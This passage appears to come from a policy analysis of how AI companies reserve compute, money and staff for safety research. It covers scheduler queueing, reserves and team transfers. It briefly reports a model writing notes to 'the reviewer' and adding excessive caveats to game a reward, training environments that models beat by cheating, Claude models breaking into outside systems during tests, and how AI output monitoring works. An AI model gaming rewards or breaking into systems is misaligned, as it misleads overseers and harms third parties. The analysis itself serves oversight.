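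> 4. The Head of Safety decides how to use this compute and is the only person who may hand any back. The Company will make up any shortfall in the next quarter, and the Chief Executive answers to the board for it. If the Company closes the safety team, the board will within 30 days appoint someone to take over the Head of Safety's powers.

The last sentence keeps the commitment in force through a reorganisation. Handing back compute should require a written reason, because the Head of Safety may be pressured to give compute up voluntarily.

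> 5. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the Company will publish the hours and the percentage, along with descriptions of 30 Safety Research projects chosen at random, weighted by compute. If it changes a definition, it will publish results under both the old and new definitions for four quarters.

A company may have good reasons to change its definition of safety work as the research changes. If it publishes results under both the old and new definitions, readers can see how much of any improvement came from the new wording.

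> 6. Only the board may suspend this commitment, for one quarter at a time, by a recorded vote and with published reasons. It may do so only if Research Compute has fallen by at least 25% since the previous quarter. A competitor's release is not a reason for suspension. To end the commitment, the board must give one year's public notice.

A company that loses a data centre needs to be able to withdraw from the commitment, and if the clause didn't allow this, managers would probably ignore it or invent an excuse. The year's notice gives researchers who joined because of the promise time to object or find another job while they still have their computing chips.

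## Reserving compute and money for safety work

Even if a company promises 50 million chip-hours a quarter for safety work, software still assigns jobs to chips minute by minute. Whether a safety experiment starts today or next week depends on how the company has set up that software and how much other work is waiting.

### How a shared cluster gives out chips

An AI company's researchers share clusters, which are large groups of chips wired together so that one job can use thousands at once. A program called a scheduler keeps the list of waiting jobs and starts each one when enough chips come free. The company controls it mainly through four settings:

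- A quota limits how many chips or chip-hours a team may use. It doesn't guarantee that any chips are free, since a company can hand out quotas that add up to more than the cluster holds.
- A priority class puts some jobs ahead of others in the line.
- Pre-emption lets an urgent job stop one that is already running. The stopped job later resumes from its last saved copy and loses whatever it had done since.
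- A reserved partition sets chips aside for named users, and nobody else can use them unless the company allows lending.

Executives make the larger decisions about compute before a job reaches the scheduler. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) introduces Chief Research Officer Mark Chen as someone who helps decide which ideas get compute and has to rank 300 internal projects.

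People close to OpenAI told The Irish Times that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests for compute refused or got too little to validate their work. Getting too little can be as bad as a refusal, because an experiment that needs 500 chips may yield nothing on 200. A team can therefore receive chips every quarter and never finish the experiment it cares about.

Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, unless Chen counted nearly all research as long-term and foundational. The complaints were about projects such as video generation, so they are only indirect evidence about safety work.

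The scheduler's logs would be better evidence than either side's description. They can record when someone submitted each job, when it started and whether another job interrupted it. Comparing how long safety jobs and capability jobs of similar size wait gives a fairly direct measure of their priority in practice. The logs leave out jobs that nobody submitted because an executive had already refused the compute credits, so an auditor would also need a list of refusals.

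### What a place in the top class is worth

The simplest way to put safety first is to give safety jobs the top priority class. A small example shows how much that helps, and how the benefit can disappear even when those jobs keep their top priority.

Suppose a cluster runs one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths vary widely around an average of 10 hours. Safety jobs occupy the cluster 5 percent of the time and other jobs occupy it 90 percent of the time. The scheduler starts the highest-priority jobs first but never interrupts a running job.

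A top-class job has to wait for any running job to finish. The cluster is busy 95 percent of the time, and the running job then has 10 hours left on average, so this part of the wait averages 9.5 hours. The average time left is as long as a whole average job because new jobs are more likely to arrive during long jobs than short ones.

The job also has to wait for the top-class jobs already in line. If top-class work takes up a share *p* of the cluster's time, it arrives at a rate of *p* hours of work per hour. When jobs typically wait *W* hours, the line therefore holds about *p* × *W* hours of top-class work. This gives:

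W = 9.5 + pW, so W = 9.5/(1 − p)

The last column of the table shows the wait if top-class jobs can also pre-empt lower-class ones.

| What is in the top class | p | Wait for a safety job | Wait for lower-class jobs | Safety wait with pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work only | 5% | 10 hours | 200 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Safety and much other work | 80% | 47.5 hours | 950 hours | 40 hours |
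| Everything | 95% | 190 hours | None left | 190 hours |

If only safety jobs are in the top priority class, they wait 10 hours instead of 190. Other jobs' wait rises only from 190 hours to 200, because there are so few safety jobs. If safety jobs can also interrupt running jobs (pre-emption), they start almost at once.

The problem begins when other work joins safety in the top class. At 80 percent, safety jobs still have the highest rank, but they wait nearly five times as long. Pre-emption barely helps, since most of the jobs ahead of them are now top-class too. Work left in the lower class waits nearly six weeks, which gives its owners a strong reason to argue for moving it up. Each promotion may be reasonable, but if all the work is promoted, being in the top class no longer gives safety any advantage.

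A company can fill its top priority class quickly. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, The Irish Times reports, and an announcement like that lets many teams claim urgency at once. Brockman's remark about lacking compute for even OpenAI's two top-ranked products suggests a more extreme case, in which top-priority jobs alone exceed the cluster's capacity. The queue then keeps growing, with no stable average wait, until people stop submitting jobs or a manager starts refusing them. But Brockman was talking about products, which also run on chips that research never uses, so we can't tell from his remark how full OpenAI's research queue was.

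The ratios between the waits in the table are more reliable than the hours themselves, which are only illustrative. If every job lasted exactly 10 hours, the waits without pre-emption would all be half as long. A real cluster also runs many jobs at once, so chips become free more often, and researchers who face a long line submit fewer jobs.

### A partition that nobody can crowd

The company could instead set aside a tenth of the cluster for safety. In the one-job example, a safety job that used to take 10 hours would then take 100. Safety work uses 5 percent of the whole cluster's capacity, so it would keep the reserved tenth busy half the time. Each job would also wait an average of 100 hours to start, for an average total of 200 hours.

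The partition protects safety jobs from other people's demand, but otherwise it looks like a poor deal. When safety had the top class to itself, its jobs finished in 20 hours, including waiting. Even with everything in the top class, they finished in 200 hours, the same as in the partition. But if total demand rose from 95 to 99 percent of the cluster and everything were top-class, a job in the shared queue would wait 990 hours, or about six weeks, while a job in the partition would still wait 100 hours.

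A somewhat larger partition gets safety jobs finished much sooner, because extra chips shorten both the job itself and the wait before it starts. If *s* is the partition's share of the cluster, the average time from submitting a safety job to finishing it is 10/(s − 0.05) hours. That is 200 hours with a 10 percent partition, 100 with 15 percent and 50 with 25 percent.

The partition must also grow with the team. Safety and alignment staff at OpenAI put in 77 percent more documented working time in September 2026 than in January, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). If the safety jobs in the example grew by the same proportion, from 5 percent of the cluster to 8.85 percent, a job on a 10 percent partition would take about 870 hours to finish, more than a month. OpenAI's stock of chips also grew over that period, so this isn't an estimate of its waits,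 but it shows how a reserve that suits a team in January can be far too small by autumn.

The partition affects everyone else immediately, because capability jobs used 90 percent of the cluster before and are now limited to exactly that share. With no spare capacity and jobs arriving irregularly, a queue builds up and never clears. To bring utilization of that share down to 95 percent, the company must cut capability work by about 5 percent. If it announces the reserve without cancelling anything, managers will soon see a growing queue next to a partition that is idle half the time, and they will want the chips back.

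The example exaggerates one drawback of partitions, because many real jobs use only a few chips. A job that needs a twentieth of the cluster runs at full speed in a partition with a tenth of it. But an experiment that needs a fifth of the cluster may not run there at all, and some experiments on the largest models could be that large. To accommodate them, a company can give safety a partition for its regular work and a limited number of top-priority runs on the main cluster for its largest jobs.

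### Where OpenAI's chips went in August 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, has rare data on how quickly a company reallocates chips after restricting one use of them. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. The figures cover only a set of OpenAI's reinforcement learning workloads, in which models learn by trial and error.

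OpenAI gives percentages without amounts, but the relative amounts follow from them. For a 17.2 percent rise in other work to replace 85 percent of a 59.2 percent fall in Astra work, other work must have been about 2.9 times as large to begin with. Per 100 units of the original total, that gives roughly:

| | Before August 7 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
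| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction freed about 15 units of compute, and about 13 of them were in use on other models within a week. OpenAI says this fits anecdotal reports that researchers redirected compute they could no longer use on Astra.

The restriction was meant to keep Astra somewhere secure, and it could do that with the total unchanged. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* is therefore too harsh when it treats the 85 percent as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work".

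The Next Web also leaves out a footnote. According to the footnote, most of the Astra compute in OpenAI's chart between July 20 and August 6, while a training pause was partly in force, was used to test new safety and security measures. The 59.2 percent fall was therefore from a baseline that was largely safety testing. The jobs that stopped on August 7 may have included safety work, and the jobs that replaced them may have included capability work on older models. OpenAI sorted the jobs by model, not by purpose, so its data don't show whether safety's share of compute rose or fell that week.

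The data show that a company has little time to redirect freed chips. If nobody has claimed them for safety in advance, other researchers will be using them within days. But a manager can't easily object that chips moved to safety would sit idle for months while people decided how to use them, at least where safety researchers have experiments ready.

OpenAI did put safety first in another queue, the one for moving jobs into its new secure environments. Many jobs had to stop until engineers moved them, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that safety and alignment jobs were moving first. These jobs apparently shared the top priority class with little else, the arrangement that worked best in the queue example. OpenAI doesn't say how much sooner they restarted.

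### Two percentages and what they measure

According to a second-hand summary in Head Topics, Chen said that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources to safety. Neither OpenAI's August post on pacing nor its September report on research acceleration gives the figure. "Computing resources" could mean all of OpenAI's compute or only its research compute.

Five to 10 percent of all the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 87,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents. If Chen meant only research compute, the range is about half that. Either range is well above a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, which is 20,600 H100-equivalents. However, the 2023 pledge was for the alignment of superintelligence, and Chen's "safety" may be much broader.

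The 20 percent figure for monitoring first appeared in OpenAI's August post, which put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and added that it varied a lot between workloads. The base therefore excludes unmonitored inference and all compute used for anything other than inference, such as the part of training that adjusts the model. At the time, OpenAI required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had tools, and for all use of Astra with tools.

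Most of the limits disappear in retelling. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives the figure correctly, as relative to the monitored workloads, and in the next sentence turns it into "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The difference depends on how much of OpenAI's computing is monitored inference:

| Monitored inference as a share of all compute | Added cost of monitoring |
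|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |

OpenAI did not disclose that share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It has probably risen since. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across "most internal and external deployment settings".

Based on the table, Chen's figure could also have a less flattering explanation. If monitored inference made up between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute in September, monitoring alone would account for a shift of 5 to 10 percent, and alignment researchers might have received no extra chips. This is only arithmetic, with no direct evidence behind it, but it is a good reason to ask what Chen was counting.

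Monitoring needs its own compute because it can't wait in a queue. OpenAI's system checks every piece of text a model produces with detectors that use little compute, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. In the queue example, even a job that could pre-empt others and had almost no competition waited half an hour on average to start. Research can wait in a queue, which makes it easier for managers to postpone.

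### A head start of 14 days

A company can also reserve time for safety work. Under a rule that Anthropic introduced in November 2026, a new model may be used for safety work for 14 days before it is used for capability research. During that time, safety researchers don't have to compete with capability researchers for it.

Researchers highly value access to strong models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. Early access to a new model is worth less than that, since everyone still has the previous model. But the previous model may be a poor substitute for alignment researchers who want to study how the newest one behaves.

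The rule has practical advantages over a share of compute. Anyone with access to the logs can check a date, while a percentage depends on the base and definition used. The reserve can't shrink as the company buys more chips. If OpenAI's August data are a guide, it also leaves few chips idle, because capability researchers can keep working with older models.

Being allowed to use a model first does little for a safety team that lacks the chips to run it, and the same chips remain in demand. If safety jobs have the top class to themselves and take 20 hours each, as in the queue example, a researcher can run 16 in a row in fourteen days (336 hours), using the results of each to design the next. If the jobs go through the 10 percent partition and take 200 hours each, there is time for only one.

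Two weeks is enough time for many tests of a finished model, but much too short for research that takes months. A company saves many intermediate versions of a model during training, so if the head start begins with the final version, capability researchers could use a nearly identical one earlier. A careful rule would cover any version stronger than the best model already in use. It would also pause the two weeks whenever safety researchers can't get chips.

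### How reserves leak

A company can reserve all the compute or money it promised for safety work and still increase the total that safety work receives by less than that amount. The best-known evidence comes from state lotteries, whose profits many American states earmark for schools. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) found that each earmarked dollar raised school spending by less than a dollar. This is what one would expect if legislators responded to the lottery money by spending some of the schools' tax money on something else.

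This is called fungibility, and it applies to compute too. Suppose safety researchers already get 40 units of compute from the ordinary research budget, and the company announces a reserve of 50 more. They would then have 90 units, but if managers take back 30 of the original 40, they have only 60, and the reserve has added just 20. An auditor who checked only the reserve would miss this, because all 50 units do go to safety.

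A floor on the total, like the one in the model clause, prevents this for the work it covers. But managers can still meet the floor by taking resources from related work that it doesn't cover. If alignment research must get 10 percent and monitoring has no floor, managers can easily take the chips from monitoring. The separate reporting lines in the clause would at least make such a cut visible.

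An earmark usually adds at least some money to its named purpose. Schools got more of each lottery dollar than the few cents predicted by the simplest economic theory, in which a legislature treats that dollar like any other income. Budgets tend to start from last year's figures, and taking money away from a named purpose attracts attention. A safety reserve can therefore be worth having even when managers offset part of it by cutting other safety funding.

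The reserve can also consist of the worst chips, as Superalignment's share reportedly did. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for speed. An Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, does about a third as many calculations per second on paper, so 3,000 A100s count as roughly 1,000 H100s. But this count doesn't correct for memory or for the speed of the links between chips. The newest models may run badly on old chips or not fit at all, which would make the reserve useless for the experiments that matter most. A simple remedy is to require that the reserve have the same mix of chips as the rest of the research cluster.

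A reserve may also become a limit on how much compute safety researchers get. A manager who would once have judged a request for extra chips on its merits can now refuse it because safety already has its own. Researchers could then lose access to the main cluster when it might be faster, such as in a quiet week. No published record from an AI company shows this happening, and the 2023 pledge can't serve as a test because Superalignment never got near the amount it was promised. A company could look for the problem by checking whether safety researchers' requests for extra compute were approved less often after the reserve began. The commitment should say that safety researchers may use the reserve and compete for all other compute on equal terms.

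A reserve set in dollars can also fail to protect safety research, because the money still has to be turned into chips. A reserve of $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours at an internal price of $2 an hour, but only 25 million if the finance department raises the price to $4. It may buy even fewer if the company has no spare chips that quarter. Companies order much of their capacity far ahead, so money that arrives in the spring may not buy chips until the following year. A company that wants to protect safety research with money should reserve it when ordering the chips, and state the amount in chip-hours. Dollar budgets work better for salaries and outside contracts.

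### Separate budgets and the price of idle chips

Research on product development offers a reason to keep separate budgets despite all these leaks, which might reasonably lead a manager to fund every project from one pool and judge each on its merits. *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* (Chao and Kavadias, 2008) examines strategic buckets, a common practice in which a company splits its development budget in advance between small improvements to existing products and radical new products. Projects then compete only with others of the same kind.

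The case for buckets starts from the fact that a small product improvement usually pays off soon and fairly predictably, while a radical project often looks worse than what the company already has for a long time. If the two compete in every budget round, the small improvement tends to win each time, even when the company would do better over ten years with some of both. In Chao and Kavadias's mathematical model, how long the company commits its resources determines the balance between the two. A reserve that managers can reopen every quarter therefore gives radical projects much less protection than one they have to leave alone for several years.

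Their model also shows that a radical bucket should be small when the market is unstable, because a long project may finish after demand for it has disappeared. Complexity favours more radical work. When a product's performance depends on many features that interact in unknown ways, small steps from the current design can leave a company stuck with a mediocre one. AI is both complex and unstable, since nobody fully understands how a model's parts interact and a study of one year's models may be out of date by the next. Their model therefore supports some reserve for long-term alignment research but doesn't determine how large it should be.

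The comparison is also incomplete because Chao and Kavadias ask how a company can get the best products for itself, whereas much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company. A manager who counted only the company's gain would set aside too little for safety, even if the bucket were ideal for the company. That strengthens the case for a reserve, but it also means the company can't be relied on to choose the amount.

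The main drawback of a reserve is that chips sit idle. In the example, the 10 percent partition stood idle half the time, which wasted 5 percent of the cluster. A tenth of what Anthropic spent on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 is about $590 million, so leaving half of a reserve that size unused would have cost roughly $300 million in six months.

Spare capacity keeps waits short, so not all of it is waste. In the shared queue, the average wait is 190 hours when the cluster is 95 percent busy, 40 hours at 80 percent and 10 hours at 50 percent. A researcher who can start the next experiment a day after getting a result learns much more in a month than one who waits a week each time.

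The company can recover most of the remaining idle time by lending safety chips to capability jobs, provided the scheduler stops those jobs as soon as a safety job arrives. A stopped job loses the work done since its last save, which is little if it saves often. Safety researchers wait a few minutes while the chips clear.

Teams that borrow chips from the safety partition can come to depend on them. A team that has used the partition every night for three months will plan its next model around it, and will then tell the head of research that reclaiming the chips would delay a launch. The scheduler should therefore reclaim them without anyone's approval. Hours lent to other teams should count as unused in the quarterly figures. If safety researchers leave most of the partition to borrowers quarter after quarter, either the reserve is too large or the safety team has too few people to use it.

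## Keeping people on safety work

Reserved chips do little for a safety team if nobody is free to run experiments on them, and researchers' time is harder to reserve than chips. A manager can assign a researcher to alignment full time and still ask her every few weeks to help with a launch. If this happens often enough, she may resign. Whether she stays on safety work depends partly on which team she belongs to.

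### Separate teams, embedded staff, or both

A company can put its safety researchers in a separate team with its own head and research plan, or it can embed one or two of them in each of the teams that train models and build products.

The main advantage of a separate team is independence. A tester will find it awkward to report that a model is dangerous the day before their boss must launch it. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, because the programme they were checking paid for their work.

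The head of a separate team can also take a warning directly to the chief executive. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, competitors were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He still delayed the launch for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared. The delay was short, and Anthropic never had to decide what to do about a bad result, but the warning reached someone who could act on it before the launch.

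A separate team can also keep working on a question unrelated to this year's product. Some of OpenAI's researchers studied how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. No such system existed, yet researchers like these developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, as Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

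The case for embedding rests on access and timing. Many faults arise during training and are easy to fix only then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one from February 2026, during reinforcement learning for its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before these habits appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the training tasks. A safety team that didn't see the model until it was finished might have found them weeks later, when removing them would have meant redoing far more training.

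Embedded researchers also hear about a design before it is final, and they can often write the fix themselves. A separate team may not learn of a decision until it is announced. Such a team is also easy to close, as OpenAI showed with Superalignment. But the loss of embedded researchers can attract less attention. If a company spreads 30 of them over 15 teams, each team has two, and one resignation halves its safety staff without changing anything on the organisation chart. Embedded researchers also tend to end up working on whatever the next launch needs.

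Most companies will want some mix. Anthropic has a standing alignment team, which the company says develops methods and data for training Claude and also tests whether its models are honest and harmless. This lets the team shape the product, but it also means the team is partly evaluating its own work.

Anthropic divided the work more clearly in April 2026. It was producing training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) faster than it could check them, and models could succeed at some of them by cheating. The company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, while the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the review process. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

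The builders knew their tasks best, but they didn't make the final decision on whether those tasks were sound. Anthropic admits that some bad environments still stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

That division suggests that safety staff who fix faults should work inside the capability teams, while the fixes should be judged by someone whose launch date doesn't depend on the result. Long-term alignment research most needs a separate team, because it doesn't help with this quarter's launch and an embedded researcher would always have something more urgent to do. The evidence is a handful of cases, and nobody has compared similar companies that organised their safety staff differently.

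### OpenAI's closed teams

Since breaking up its Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI has closed at least two more teams with "readiness" or "alignment" in their names. Each time, it moved people to other groups, and critics saw a retreat from safety. A company can keep every researcher and still retreat from safety if it loses the team's shared plan and the person who argued for it.

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was among those who left. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and his count was rough. He also said that some of those who stayed had found similar work on other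 teams. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, a response that doesn't contradict his count.

The next team to close was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced the closure in his farewell post, where he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready. He said he wanted to publish more freely and work independently of the industry, and he did not present his departure as a protest. OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups and said it supported his decision. Critics saw a pattern in this closure and that of the Superalignment team. Brundage's reasons for leaving make that interpretation less certain, although a company that valued the team's advice could have appointed a new head.

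OpenAI had announced a third team, Mission Alignment, a month before Brundage left. It closed the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work in other groups, but didn't specify which ones.

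According to dev.ua, OpenAI told the press that Mission Alignment was a support unit that explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, and that the whole company now shared this job. Despite its name, the team did not do alignment research, so closing it is much weaker evidence about safety research than closing Superalignment.

OpenAI also lost several safety leaders in 2026. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists the heads of safety systems and of ethics among the year's departures, along with Achiam. The same list of ten includes the heads of revenue, operations, marketing and robotics, so OpenAI was losing senior people outside safety too. Showing that safety staff left for reasons specific to their group would require comparing their departure rate with that of other staff.

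Anthropic had a similar loss in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", The Decoder reported. He gave no example in that passage and included himself in the criticism, so it is hard to tell whether he meant budgets, deadlines or something more personal.

### David Robinson's account

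Early in October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, though some headlines called him its safety chief. He therefore knew a great deal about what happened before a launch, but probably less about how executives allocated computing chips.

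Robinson's main complaint was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He told NPR, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots. But he said AI agents that take actions in the world need far more redundancy, of the kind that lets an aircraft mechanic tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

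Robinson also described how running a company this way affects its safety staff. He had thought of staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had very little time to seek larger changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. In his first interview, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he called the activity inside OpenAI frantic and said people were working at the limit of their reserves.

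This is a different failure from the one at Superalignment, whose researchers couldn't get the chips they wanted. Robinson's group had a role in every launch, which is the influence that supporters of embedding want for safety staff, but the launches used up its time. If he is right, a safety group can be consulted and still be too busy to do the work it thinks most important.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training that summer. A pause might give safety staff time to catch up, or it might fill their days with the checks needed to end it, and OpenAI didn't say in its reply how they spend their time. Robinson gave no figures for hours or vacancies either, and a few months of his team's calendars would make his account much stronger. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but said the decision to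 speak was entirely his own.

### What earlier interviews found

Similar complaints predate the current AI race. In the late 2010s, companies that used AI hired "responsible AI" staff to keep products from being unfair, intrusive or harmful. Two groups of researchers interviewed these staff about their work.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many did responsible AI work on top of the job their company officially gave them and rewarded them for. Their employers tended to act only after bad publicity or when a new law looked likely.

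*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews. Interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they had few numbers to show in a culture that relied on metrics. Frequent reorganisations made their work harder. An ethics specialist might win over a product manager who was then moved elsewhere, and the specialist would have to find out who now ran the product and start again.

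Since these people usually had little formal power, they relied on their standing with colleagues. Raising a problem could weaken that standing, so trying to apply the company's ethics policy was in effect a personal risk. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

The samples are small, and people with grievances may be more willing to give interviews. Most interviewees worked on matters such as fairness in ordinary products, years before AI agents broke into other companies, so the studies can't show how common these troubles are at OpenAI or Anthropic now. But they do make it less likely that the squeeze Robinson described came only from the extraordinary events of 2026.

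### The transfers of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had moved people to safety or security, but the moves differ in almost every important respect.

In April, Anthropic's security team began what the company describes as a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Where necessary, the effort took precedence over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back, and most had done so by early summer. The reassignments therefore lasted a few months and were largely over when Anthropic announced them on August 31. The 150 engineers were close to 3 percent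 of Anthropic's staff in September, and a somewhat larger share of its smaller staff in April.

The engineers moved to security three months before the July incidents came to light. In those incidents, Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* could give the impression that the move came later, because it reported the transfer in August as something the company was doing, in a story about its response to the incidents. The actual timing is slight evidence against the theory that a company turns to safety only after something goes wrong. The evidence is weaker than if the engineers had moved to alignment, because security also protects the company's own secrets.

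In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced further moves. He wrote that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur doesn't say which teams the second group was leaving or when anyone would return.

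| Move | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | About 150 product engineers | Security, reliability, privacy | Loan of a few months |
| Anthropic, April | Researchers in pre-training and reinforcement learning, number not given | Safeguards, security | Loan of a few months |
| Anthropic, by November | Dozens, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards | Not given |
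| Anthropic, announced in November | More than 100, origin not given | The same four areas | Not given |
| OpenAI, by September | 25 percent of production engineers | Security | Not given |

Adding up Anthropic's rows would be a mistake because the "dozens" may include researchers who had already moved in April, and most of the 150 engineers had probably gone back to their products before the last group moved.

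None of these accounts includes the number of people who went to alignment research. Security appears in every row, partly because a production engineer can be useful in security within days, while someone new to alignment may need months to learn which experiments are worth running. Reinforcement learning researchers are an exception because they already know how models learn to cheat. Moving them slows capability work more than moving product engineers does, but it probably also helps alignment more.

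The November group of more than 100 people could be a large addition to Anthropic's safety staff, even if only half of them worked on alignment. Olson's count, as Mentat summarised it, left about 170 safety staff for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. But Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says it was using the extra six weeks to move the employees. Some of them may have had less to do until January anyway. If they go back when training starts, safety work will have gained about six weeks of their time.

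The results so far come from Anthropic itself. It says the April effort cut the number of accounts with standing access to its models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By November the effort had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. An outside auditor could check each of these results, although the significance of the last depends on how serious the issues were. Anthropic also admits that the effort missed model testing, especially by outside firms. The teams met their exit criteria, but those criteria did not cover this testing, where the July incidents occurred.

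OpenAI has published even less about its transfer, with no exit criteria and no list of completed work. Transferring a quarter of its production engineers is still a proportionally larger sacrifice than transferring 3 percent of a company.

### A "code red" for ChatGPT

AI companies can move people quickly when they want to. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and shifted staff to ChatGPT and image generation because Google's latest AI was doing well, The Information reported. News reports of his memo said OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible.

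OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within about ten days. Most of the work on it must have come before the memo, so we can't judge from the release what the extra people achieved. The memo itself is more instructive because it came from the one executive every team had to obey and named the projects that would wait, so managers knew right away whose requests to refuse.

When OpenAI pledged compute to its Superalignment team, it did not name any project that would get less, so the managers who divided the chips each quarter had to choose one themselves.

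Anthropic's effort in April looks much more like the code red. Amodei had said in December that "we don't have to do any code reds", meaning that Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had less to fear from each new rival model. Four months later, Anthropic stopped most new product features for the sake of security. It improved on OpenAI's version by deciding in advance what each team had to finish before its members returned to their usual work. No AI company has announced anything comparable for alignment research. One reason may be that such research has no obvious end point, so executives would have to release staff without knowing when they would return.

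An emergency is also a poor way to staff research that takes years. Even a code red for alignment would end, and the borrowed engineers would return to their usual teams. It could still clear a backlog, such as overdue tests or faulty training environments. The permanent team keeps the work going afterwards, and other parts of the company may borrow its staff whenever they have an emergency of their own.

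### Signs that a team is hollowing out

A safety team can lose most of its research capacity while its name and published headcount stay the same. Suppose all 20 people on a team work on its own research plan. A year later the team still has 20 people, but four are on loan to a product launch and the other 16 spend two days of a five-day week testing products. The plan now gets the work of 16 × 3/5 = 9.6 people, less than half of what it had.

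Someone with access to the company's records can look for several signs. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a way to check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to other teams pass their end date | The emergency really did last longer | Whether capability teams also lent people, and got them back sooner |
| Launch work takes a growing share of the week | More dangerous models need more tests | Whether the company hired testers or took researchers |
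| The head leaves and a more junior person takes over | A good internal successor | Whether the new head attends the same meetings and wins as many requests |
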